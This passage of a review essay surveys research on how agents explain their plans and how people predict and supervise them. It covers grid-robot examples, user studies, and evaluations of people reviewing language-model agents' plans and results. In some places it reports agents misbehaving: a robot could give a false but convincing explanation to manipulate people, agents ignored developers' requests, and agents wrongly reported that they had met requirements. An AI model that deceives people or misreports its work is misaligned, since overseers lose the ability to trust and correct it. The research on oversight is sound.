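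The user can also correct the robot, for instance by saying "But the microwave is open!" This addresses a weakness of ordinary model reconciliation, which assumes the agent's model is correct. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states this assumption explicitly. In the microwave example, though, the robot accepts the correction without checking it, so a mistaken user could introduce a new error.

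Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It was right every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. Many errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a dictionary of these names raised accuracy on missing preconditions from 79% to 92%. One of the researchers and the language model that ran the system judged the answers, and there has been no user study yet.

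### Explanations that persuade

A false explanation can also make a plan look right. Suppose the robot takes a ten-move route through column 4 and falsely tells the caretaker, who already knows about the two real walls, that there is another wall at (3,3). The route is now optimal in the caretaker's model, as it would be after a true explanation, and the caretaker can't tell the difference without going to look. The definition of model reconciliation excludes such explanations because every correction must agree with the agent's model. The 2017 paper acknowledges that a planner without this restriction could deceive people. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) likewise warns that an agent that can model people's beliefs could use this ability to manipulate them.

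A true explanation can also leave out something important. Suppose the building's designer put the wall at (2,3) to make the robot and anyone walking with it pass an advertisement at (3,3). All nine shortest routes go through (3,3). The two walls fully justify the robot's plan, but the caretaker doesn't learn why the wall at (2,3) is there.

Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, extend model reconciliation to cover such hidden intentions. Their explanation includes the usual facts that make the plan optimal, plus any needed to show that every optimal plan serves the designer's goal. It then identifies a different design choice that would have allowed an optimal plan to avoid that goal. On the grid, the designer could have left out the wall at (2,3), which would have let the robot take a six-move route through column 2 and miss the advertisement. Designers may prefer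 to hide their goals, so Caglar and colleagues expect such explanations to come from an independent tool. Someone has to give the tool a guess about the designer's goal, because it cannot work that out itself.

One study tested these explanations on 120 people, who chose routes for simulated robots in six scenarios. The robot always recommended a route with advertisements, and watching it take that route took about 37% longer than watching it take the alternative. Participants received a fixed payment, so they had a reason to avoid the advertisements. One group got no explanation. Another learned why the recommended route was best for the robot, for example because the robot was too wide for a gap. The last group also learned that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements and had arranged the scene accordingly.

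People who learned about the designer's intentions trusted the designer more. Their average trust score was 0.77, compared with 0.71 for those who got only the robot's reasons and 0.65 for those who got no explanation. When there were two routes, they also chose the one without advertisements only 18% of the time, compared with 56% for people who got only the robot's reasons.

Caglar and colleagues suggest that people didn't resist the advertisements because they took so little time, and that many participants tried to help the designer. One feared "failing the brief" by avoiding the advertisements. This seems plausible, because people doing paid online tasks could easily take the designer's wish as an instruction. The effect might reverse if the designer were a company trying to sell them something. The study still shows that people can understand a hidden motive, trust its owner more and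 act against their own interest, so a rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation has helped.

### Changing the behaviour instead

An agent can sometimes choose behaviour that people will understand without an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three kinds. An explicable plan is close to what the observer expects, a legible plan reveals the agent's goal, and a predictable plan reveals its remaining steps.

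If the caretaker knows of neither wall, the route they expect is impossible and the robot has to explain itself. If they know about both walls but wrongly believe there is another at (3,3), they expect a ten-move route through column 4, which the robot could take. This explicable plan adds two moves to every trip, while telling the caretaker that (3,3) is free would take one sentence. The plan also leaves the false belief in place and may strengthen it.

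The extra cost can be much larger. In an earlier version of the rescue study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. If the robot will make similar trips many times, explaining is usually more efficient, because the user has to learn each fact only once.

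Legible behaviour helps an observer who doesn't know the goal. Suppose the caretaker knows the map but not whether the robot is heading for (1,5) or (5,5). Both goals are eight moves from the start, and the robot can reach (3,4) in five moves on its way to either. If it then goes up, it reveals nothing, but if it goes left, it is probably heading for (1,5). Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, calculate how strongly the observer should believe in each goal from the ratio

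R = (cost of the best plan for the goal) / (cost of the best plan that includes the actions so far)

The probability of a goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a smaller τ means that the observer draws stronger conclusions. Persiani and Hellström stress that this calculation has to use the observer's idea of the robot's task. If the caretaker doesn't know about the walls, the robot's first move to the right looks like a detour on the way to (1,5). R is then 4/6 for (1,5) and 8/8 = 1 for (5,5), so with τ = 0.1 the caretaker is 97% sure of the wrong goal. The robot can't prevent this for long by choosing a different route, because every route to (1,5) has to go around these walls.

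Turning left early doesn't make the robot's plan longer, but legible plans often are longer. Persiani and Hellström found a trade-off between legibility and efficiency on standard planning problems, and in some problems the plans couldn't be made much more legible. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested legible motion in a robot arm that helps people with motor impairments reach for objects. The user steers with a joystick, and the arm moves in a way that shows which object it has inferred the user wants. Users understood what the robot had inferred significantly better than with ordinary assistance, and they put less effort into steering.

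Predictable behaviour suits an observer who already knows the goal. If the caretaker knows that the robot is heading to (1,5), moving left from (3,4) leaves two shortest ways to finish, while moving up leaves only one. The more legible move is therefore the less predictable one. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes the same conflict in physical robots, where exaggerated motion can reveal the goal sooner but is further from what people expect.

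On the grid, the robot can also become more predictable without lengthening its plan, since going up first leaves three possible routes instead of six. In other problems, the agent may need a longer plan to be predictable. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, such a plan can even begin with actions that make no sense to the observer, as long as only one way of finishing remains afterwards. The observer may still want an explanation of those first actions.

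## Do people predict an agent better after seeing its plans or action sequences?

A person can find a robot's route sensible and still be unable to predict what the robot will do tomorrow. To find out whether an explanation helps people predict an agent's behaviour, researchers have to ask for predictions and check them against what the agent does, but most don't. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study of any kind.

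### What a prediction test measures

Researchers may test how well people understand an agent by asking them to predict its next action, predict several of its actions, name its goal, or say how well they think they understand it. These measures can give different results. Someone may know that the grid robot is heading for (1,5) but guess its first move wrong, because up and right are equally good. Someone else may have no idea where the robot is going but predict each time that it will repeat its last move, which gets five of the last seven moves right on the route in the earlier table.

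A person's score also means little unless we know how well they could do by guessing. With four possible moves, random guesses are right 25% of the time. But always answering "up" gets half of the robot's eight moves right, so researchers should compare people's scores with those from the best simple rule as well as from random guessing.

Someone guessing a whole route is unlikely to get it right, because there are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves and only nine of them are shortest routes to the goal. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a test in which learners see a new environment and have to indicate the robot's entire optimal trajectory. If they get it wrong, they see the correct trajectory next to their own. Scoring such a test needs care when several routes tie, as the grid robot's nine do.

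A test can also fail to measure understanding because the explanation contains the answer. If a plan reads "right, right, up" and the question is what the robot will do next, people can just read it out. A perfect score would show only that they can read the plan. Researchers instead have to ask about situations that the explanation doesn't cover, as Lage and colleagues did with states they had left out of their summaries. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people first watched agents play StarCraft II, with or without explanations, then used what they had learned to predict the next action in new footage.

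In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people saw part of an agent's trajectory, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Their second predictions were significantly better with explanations from the paper's language-model method than with two other kinds of automatic explanation or no explanation, and about as good as with explanations written by human experts. Both predictions were about the same trajectory, so the result doesn't show that people could predict the agent's actions on other trajectories.

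### The next action

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), 124 people who had never taken a course in AI watched an agent steer a tank and predicted its decisions. The tank had to attack one of four objects, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. Participants predicted each decision before they saw the explanation of it, so an explanation could help them predict only later decisions.

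After each of 14 decisions, all participants saw what the tank had attacked. One group saw only this, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. Saliency maps are heat maps showing which parts of the input most influenced the agent. Reward bars split the score the agent expects from each action into types, such as points for destroying enemy forts and losses for damaging friendly ones.

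No group predicted best on all 14 decisions, and none improved as they went on. On three decisions, people who saw both explanations did worst and people who saw none did best. In one of these, one person without explanations reasoned correctly that the tank would attack the enemy with the least health, while another with both explanations tried to combine everything they had seen and predicted wrongly. On four other decisions, at least three-quarters of people were right even without explanations. On another four, no group did better than guessing.

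Reward bars did seem to help people predict how the agent would treat enemy tanks. It ignored them unless a tank was the only enemy left, while many people expected it to protect a friendly city from them. On all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, both groups that saw reward bars predicted better than both groups that didn't, although on two of the three the groups with reward bars still did no better than guessing.

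At the end of the study, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. Those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent was too cautious about hitting its own side, an error it had learned from random moves during training. So people can learn to describe an agent better without predicting its next action more reliably.

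Saliency maps and reward bars do not show what the agent will do later. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to explaining with action sequences. When a user asks why the agent went up instead of down, the paper's program simulates the agent's route and the route that would follow from the user's suggestion. Extra networks, trained alongside the agent, estimate how strongly each source of reward affects each state. The program averages these estimates along each route and describes the difference in words. For example, it may report that going down leads through regions influenced by "dangerous blue obstacles" and that going up feels safer.

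The researchers tested this on 81 people, who watched an agent cross three small rooms containing coloured shapes and predicted whether it would go up or down in each one. Some shapes were dangerous to the agent, but nobody told the participants which. The researchers chose the dangerous shape in the first room only after each person had answered, so that everyone's first prediction was wrong and they had something to learn. The table shows how many people were right in the other two rooms.

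| What people saw after each prediction | Second room | Third room | Both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and comparison of the two routes | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Correct answer and average expected reward of each route | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Correct answer and heat map of expected reward | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 75% | 70% | 55% |

A person who guessed would be right in both rooms 25% of the time. People shown the comparison of routes did significantly better than people shown only the correct answer, but not significantly better than people shown the other two explanations. With about 20 people per group, though, a study will more often than not fail to detect a true difference of 20 percentage points.

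The cause of the improvement is less clear. The text said which colour was dangerous, the one fact people needed in the next room, whereas people with heat maps or average rewards had to work it out. Everyone who read the colour also read the comparison, so the experiment can't show which helped. A group that read only "blue is dangerous" would have separated the two effects.

### Several steps ahead

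Two other studies covered longer stretches of behaviour. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains an agent that plays a small strategy game. Its program draws a graph of how the number of one kind of unit affects the number of another. An arrow might show that having more barracks leads to more long-range fighters.

Eight experienced strategy players answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later. One question was how the agent would respond if the enemy built heavy fighters, with eight possible answers, such as building a barracks and then long-range fighters. Players got 8 of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 of 8 without it.

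Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and its sample is too small to support a stronger claim. If each player answered one question in each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. The conditions also differed in other ways, because players could look back at earlier states and see feature attribution scores only when they didn't have the graph. Another question was which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy fighters, and a player could largely read the answer off the arrows.

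In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) ran a much larger study, with 231 people and a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. Everyone received the same policy, a decision tree with three levels of questions about the traffic. Some people saw it as a tree diagram, and others saw it as a program, text from a template, or simplified text.

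Participants watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next set of actions from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They answered once without an explanation and again with it in front of them. The explanation didn't state the answer, because people had to apply the policy to the traffic they saw. The researchers combined accuracy with confidence in one score:

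score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Each sum runs over the four questions. δ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who replaces a moderately confident wrong answer (−0.6) with a very confident right one (+0.8) gains 1.4 points.

After adjusting for their first answers, people with the tree diagram got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the template text. On the combined score, people with either the tree or the program did better than people with the simplified text. This advantage was smaller for people with little experience of computer science.

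Here the content was identical, and the format alone changed how well people predicted. If a study shows a plan as a picture and a policy as text, people may therefore predict better from one only because of its format. The policy was also unusually easy to show, because a tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight outcomes. It is closer to the three-clause rule for the grid robot than to a network that plays Pac-Man.

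### The agent's goal

Towers and colleagues argue that the next action is a poor test for agents that learn to collect rewards over a long period. They asked people to identify the agent's goal instead. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward:

- one point for each dot it ate
- one point for each energy pill and for each ghost it ate while the pill's effect lasted
- half a point for every time step it stayed alive
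- minus half a point for every time step it stayed alive, so that it tried to lose a life quickly

The researchers took 20 moments of play, five from each agent, and explained what every agent would do in each one. They recruited 100 people online. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions for each kind. Every question asked them to choose one of the four goals, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

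Two of the explanations describe the future: Towers's clips from similar situations, and the expected rewards for each of the next 40 steps, given in words and a graph. The other two explain only the next action, one in a sentence and the other with a saliency map. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident". People rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | People with 3 or 4 of 4 right | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
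|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip from a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected future rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With saliency maps, about 5 people in 100 got at least three of four questions right, as would be expected if everybody had guessed. People who saw clips did clearly better, but they still chose the wrong goal almost half the time, even though there were only four goals to choose from and the agents had been trained to behave differently.

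Accuracy also depended on the agent's goal. With clips, people recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts in 69% of cases, but the dot-eating agent in only 41%. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the hunter more often than they identified it correctly. They recognised the agent that tried to lose a life in 45% of cases, and otherwise mostly mistook it for the hunter or the survivor.

Expected rewards worked well for only one agent, the one that tried to lose a life. People identified it half the time, probably because it was the only agent whose expected rewards were negative. For the other three, accuracy averaged about 30%. With the sentence about the next action, people recognised the survivor 47% of the time and the other agents an average of about 23% of the time. But they chose survival in 36% of all their answers, so some of their success with the survivor came from guessing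 survival often. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every agent.

This is the best evidence so far that people learn more about an agent from a stretch of its behaviour than from an explanation of a single action. The clips were recordings of past behaviour rather than plans that an agent had computed, so this isn't evidence about plans in the strict sense. The clips also differed from the other explanations in both content and medium, since they were videos and the others were sentences, a graph or a still image. Comparing a clip with a written account of it would show how much of the advantage came from the video. Comparing it with a randomly chosen clip of the same agent would show whether it matters that the situation is similar.

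The researchers list other weaknesses. They didn't check whether participants were paying attention during the survey, some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly. An agent is hard to recognise if, for example, it misses the dots it is trying to eat.

### Feeling sure and being right

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Across all four explanations, they were confident in 54% of their answers and got 38% of those right, compared with 31% of the answers they were less sure about. This small gap is partly because people were most confident about the clips, which also worked best.

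With clips, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, except that the five "very unconfident" answers were mostly right. Towers and colleagues also report that, with the sentence about the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. That pattern comes from the two ends of the scale, which had 9 and 48 answers. Accuracy was about 29% at each of the three levels in between.

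People's ratings of their own understanding are even more misleading. They thought they understood the agent's goal almost as well from the sentence about its next action as from the clips, but with the sentence they identified the goal correctly only about half as often. They gave the lowest rating to the expected rewards, which came second in accuracy. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the next action and the expected rewards would pick the less informative explanation. People may be rating how easy the explanation itself is to follow. It is easy to understand that the agent will move left, but most goals are compatible with that move.

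Tambwekar and Gombolay found a similar gap. People rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree diagram, although they predicted better with the tree. Before the test, half the participants watched a video of the car crashing, and the other half watched it reach a finish line. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent, but their predictions were no less accurate.

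Better explanations can also be tiring. In the tank game, people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps. Users may therefore reject an explanation that would have helped them.

In the study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, people's opinions of their explanations were more accurate. About 89% of those who called their explanation useful predicted the agent correctly in both rooms. These participants saw the right answer after each prediction, which gave them something to base their opinion on. In ordinary use, people can get the same kind of feedback by watching the agent, but only if they predict what it will do first. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) proposes building prediction tests into the explanation, so that a program can detect when a learner's idea of the policy is wrong and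 choose the next example accordingly.

### Plan against policy

None of these studies gives one group of people an agent's plan and another group its policy. The closest is *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), which uses teams of robots that share tasks such as rescuing victims and fighting fires. Each robot has its own policy and sees only the cells around it, so the order in which the team finishes its tasks can change from one run to the next.

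Their program simulates 100 runs and turns each into a diagram of tasks. An arrow joins two tasks only if one had to come before the other, and each task is labelled with the names of the robots that did it. The program uses these diagrams to show users the three most frequent team plans with their probabilities, a table of which robots do which tasks, and a list of ordering rules. The alternative display shows a separate policy graph for each robot, side by side, with that robot's most likely task sequence highlighted.

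Twenty people used both displays and answered six questions with each. They got 4.25 right on average with the team plans and 3.1 with the policy graphs, a significant difference. However, they rated the team plans significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, even though they already knew how many questions they had got right.

The result doesn't settle whether plans are better than policies. The policy graphs also highlighted sequences, so both displays contained something like a plan. The team plans showed cooperation directly, while users of the graphs had to work it out from several diagrams. Combining the diagrams can mislead users, because each robot's most likely sequence may not be part of the team's most likely run. The displays also differed in format, which the motorway study showed can matter a lot. Many questions were of the form "Must this task always come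 before that one?", which the list of ordering rules was designed to answer. These questions tested how easily people could find facts in a display, and guessing would give the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time.

In a second experiment, 21 people used explanations that answered questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. People predicted significantly better with these new explanations than with ones the researchers adapted from a method for single agents. The new explanations also listed conditions that might apply, such as a task that "may" have to come first, while the older kind listed only conditions that were certain to apply. For the "why not" questions, people read an explanation of a failure on one map, then made a prediction about another, so at least these questions tested whether they could apply what they had learned.

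*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes another comparison that comes close. It compares a written summary of a policy with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for the same three agents, and asks people to match each summary to a video of the right agent. But the clips are samples meant to represent the whole policy, so both the written summary and the clips explain a policy.

There seems to be no published experiment that sets a plan directly against a policy, with the same agent and the same questions. The grid robot shows what such an experiment would need. One group would see the eight-move plan and another the three-clause rule (left in the top row, right in the four cells below the wall, up everywhere else). A third group would see both, and a fourth only the map and the goal, which everyone would have. The plan and the rule would both be text of similar length. The answers would then depend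 heavily on which questions the researchers asked:

| Question | People with the plan | People with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Next move from (3,2), on the planned route | can read that it is up | can work out that it is up |
| Next move from (4,3), after a gust of wind | have to infer it from the goal | can work out that it is up |
| Next move from (2,2), after a builder removes the wall at (2,3) | have to guess whether the robot replans | will say right, which is wrong if the robot replans |

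The results would favour the plan if a study used only the first kind of question, and the rule if it used only the second. The answer to the third kind depends on whether the robot replans. Researchers would therefore have to report results for each kind of question separately, and run the experiment both with an agent that replans and with one that doesn't.

They would also need more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65%, a study needs about 170 people in each group if each person answers one question. Asking each person more questions would reduce that number, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

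The grid would be only a start, because it makes the policy too easy to read. For a Pac-Man agent, researchers would first need a policy description short enough for people to use, and any error in it would make the policy group's predictions worse. The plan group would have a different problem, because the agent may not follow its plan. Even accurate plans might not help people predict an agent as much as they helped Chung and colleagues' networks predict MuZero.

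Games and small grids also make prediction easier than it would be at work, because the screen shows nearly everything that matters and the rules are short. Most participants spend between ten minutes and two hours on the task, whereas someone who supervises a warehouse robot for a year will see far more of its behaviour than any summary contains, and may learn its patterns without an explanation. For that person, a plan is probably most useful when the robot does something new, and a test of typical situations would not measure that benefit.

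## Do plans help people supervise language-model agents?

People who supervise language-model agents must decide, for example, whether to let an agent book a flight or change a company's software. Many products show them a written plan before the agent starts.

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the "plan mode" in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. When the developer asks for a change, the agent explores the existing code without editing it, then writes a plan listing the files it intends to modify and the changes it intends to make. The developer can ask for revisions or, in some tools, edit the plan directly. The agent starts work once the developer approves. Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that use a web browser, also lets people edit the plan before the agent starts, and it asks for approval again before any action that can't be undone.

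A classical planner can use its model of the task to prove that its plan reaches the goal, and sometimes that no better plan exists. A language model writes a plan as it writes any other text. Usually no separate program checks that the steps will work, let alone that they are the best ones, so the person who reads the plan is often the only check on it. The agent may also not follow its plan, as Oota and colleagues found.

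Suppose a coding agent plans to add a trash folder to a bookmark manager. The developer approves the plan by letting the agent go ahead. They can predict the agent's behaviour if they can say what it will do in a case the plan doesn't mention, such as a deleted bookmark that belonged to two lists. They detect an error if they notice that deleted bookmarks will still appear in search results. A developer can approve a plan without reading it, or understand it well and still miss the error, so a study of approval, prediction or error detection alone provides little evidence about the other two.

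### Editing plans for everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people a simulated assistant and six everyday tasks. They split the participants into four groups of about 60, based on whether they could edit the assistant's plan and whether they could control its execution. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Participants who controlled execution saw each action in advance and could approve it, comment on it or replace it.

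People in a pilot study had rated three of the tasks as riskier than the others: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The assistant's plans for these three all had flaws, while its plans for the less risky tasks (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan) were all correct. The main study therefore can't separate the effect of a task's risk from the effect of a bad plan.

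The table shows the average quality of the plans, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often the assistant produced the right result.

| Task | Original plan | After editing | Right result: no control | Edited plan only | Controlled execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
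| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All tasks | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing improved only the currency plan. That plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few got the right result even when they could edit. Editing made the correct plans worse on average, especially for the alarms, where people who could edit the plan got the right result significantly less often.

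Controlling execution helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who saw this choice before it took effect could correct it, though most didn't. Across the whole study, the assistant had a perfect plan in 717 cases but still produced a wrong result in 235 of them. These failures usually happened because it filled in the details of an action wrongly or failed to produce a valid action, and people couldn't have caught these errors by reading the plan.

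People were also asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit, the reported averages work out at about 87% trust for both the flawed and the correct plans. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and looked plausible. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

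The researchers counted trust in any plan with a score below 5 as misplaced, which is too strict. The credit card plan scored 3 but led to the right result 78% of the time without help, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust, because 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it, and it never worked for them.

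Editing the plan made the work more demanding and frustrating. It also made people less confident in the plans, but no better at telling which plans to trust. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models. A current agent would probably make fewer mistakes, but people who rarely see mistakes may look for them less carefully.

The study measured approval through the questions about trust and measured error detection indirectly, through people's corrections. It did not test whether people could predict the assistant's next action.

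### Choosing between two plans

People may also choose badly when they compare plans. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer mathematics and trivia questions using plans written by language models. For each of 300 questions, people saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help them more. They then received one of the two at random and carried it out themselves, with a calculator or a web search.

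A plan might do well only because skilled people happened to receive it. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the probability of a right answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ sets how strongly skill affects the result. The model treats solving times similarly. A plan is more helpful than another for the same question if its β is lower.

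The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of mathematics questions and 56% of trivia questions. With about 150 questions of each kind, neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected by chance. Individuals did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, so differences in taste don't explain this result.

People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. They also liked familiar methods. One question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game, given 345 points in 15 games and the number of other shots per game. Most people preferred a plan that worked out the total from three-point shots over all 15 games and then divided. Only 30% of those who used it got the right answer on the first attempt. Everyone succeeded with the other plan, which divided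 345 by 15 first and so used smaller numbers.

People in this study carried out the plans themselves rather than supervising an agent, but the researchers also gave the plans to an agent based on GPT-4o. The plan that people preferred was the better one for the agent in 55% of the mathematics questions and 49% of the trivia questions. People had chosen plans for their own use, so they might do better if asked to choose for an agent. Still, training a model to write plans that users like may not make the plans work better.

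Some of the flaws were almost impossible to see by reading the plan. For one trivia question, a plan used a single search to find a fact, and the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The alternative plan split the search in two and worked every time. A trial run would have exposed this problem.

### Reviewing a coding agent's plan

Even developers, who are responsible for the code, may not read plans carefully. Of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or otherwise rushed the review. Five had approved plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the result later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another described answering the agent's repeated requests for confirmation with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".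 Approval rates alone are therefore weak evidence that people understood the plans. Felder and colleagues mention HULA, a system that requires engineers to approve a plan before coding starts, where engineers approved 82% of the plans.

The interviews also showed why reading a plan carefully may not be enough. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a network connection that a company rule made impossible. The rule was deep inside another team's documentation, and nothing in the plan showed that the agent hadn't seen it.

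The researchers built Waypoint to make such gaps visible. A Waypoint plan lists the agent's assumptions and marks whether each is based on the existing code, an outside source, a test the agent will run later, or nothing. It shows important decisions alongside the alternatives the agent rejected, and collapses details that only the agent needs. Each phase ends with criteria for completion, such as a test that must pass. Developers can comment on any part of the plan or reject an assumption, and the agent revises the plan in response.

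Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. They used Waypoint for one and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. After the developers approved the plans, the agents implemented all 32 without human help.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
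| Separate requests, questions and comments | 83 | 54 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

With Waypoint, developers spent more of their effort on what the software should do and how to test it, and less on how the plan was laid out. Fifteen of the 16 also said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Scores on a three-question quiz showed no significant difference, but so short a quiz could easily have missed a moderate one. Two questions were about the existing code and one was about the plan the developer had just approved, so the quiz tested comprehension and not whether developers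 could predict what the agent would do.

Developers were therefore more willing to approve Waypoint plans, although they did not understand measurably more. It's hard to say whether that willingness was justified. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, but so did 16 that agents produced without any plan, so the tests were too easy to show a benefit from either kind of review. One implementation from the ordinary plan mode passed every test even though the agent had stopped before making the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

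The last row of the table is more encouraging, as agents usually did what developers asked, such as adding a 30-day limit on the trash folder. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the ordinary plan mode concerned testing or delivering the work in stages. However, Waypoint also instructs the agent to check the plan's criteria while it works, which may have helped more than the way developers reviewed the plan. The extra checking made implementation slower and more expensive, averaging 21.7 minutes and $4.15 with Waypoint, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without it.

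The study measured approval and how developers felt about it. The researchers put no known errors into the plans, so they could not measure how many errors the developers missed.

### Checking the finished work

Some errors arise only after the user approves the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants could edit the plan, watch the agent and take over the browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, which happened six times, the agent couldn't find the ticket price for children and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family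 lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

A plan with the step "look up the ticket prices" contains neither assumption. The researchers point out that many such assumptions arise at moments nobody can foresee while reviewing the plan.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of steps resembles a plan, and a sensible series of steps evidently made some wrong answers more convincing.

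For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's actions. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain didn't come from catching more errors.

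When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display instead of 271, but the study was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they had accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed to this, because it repeated the agent's claims and showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

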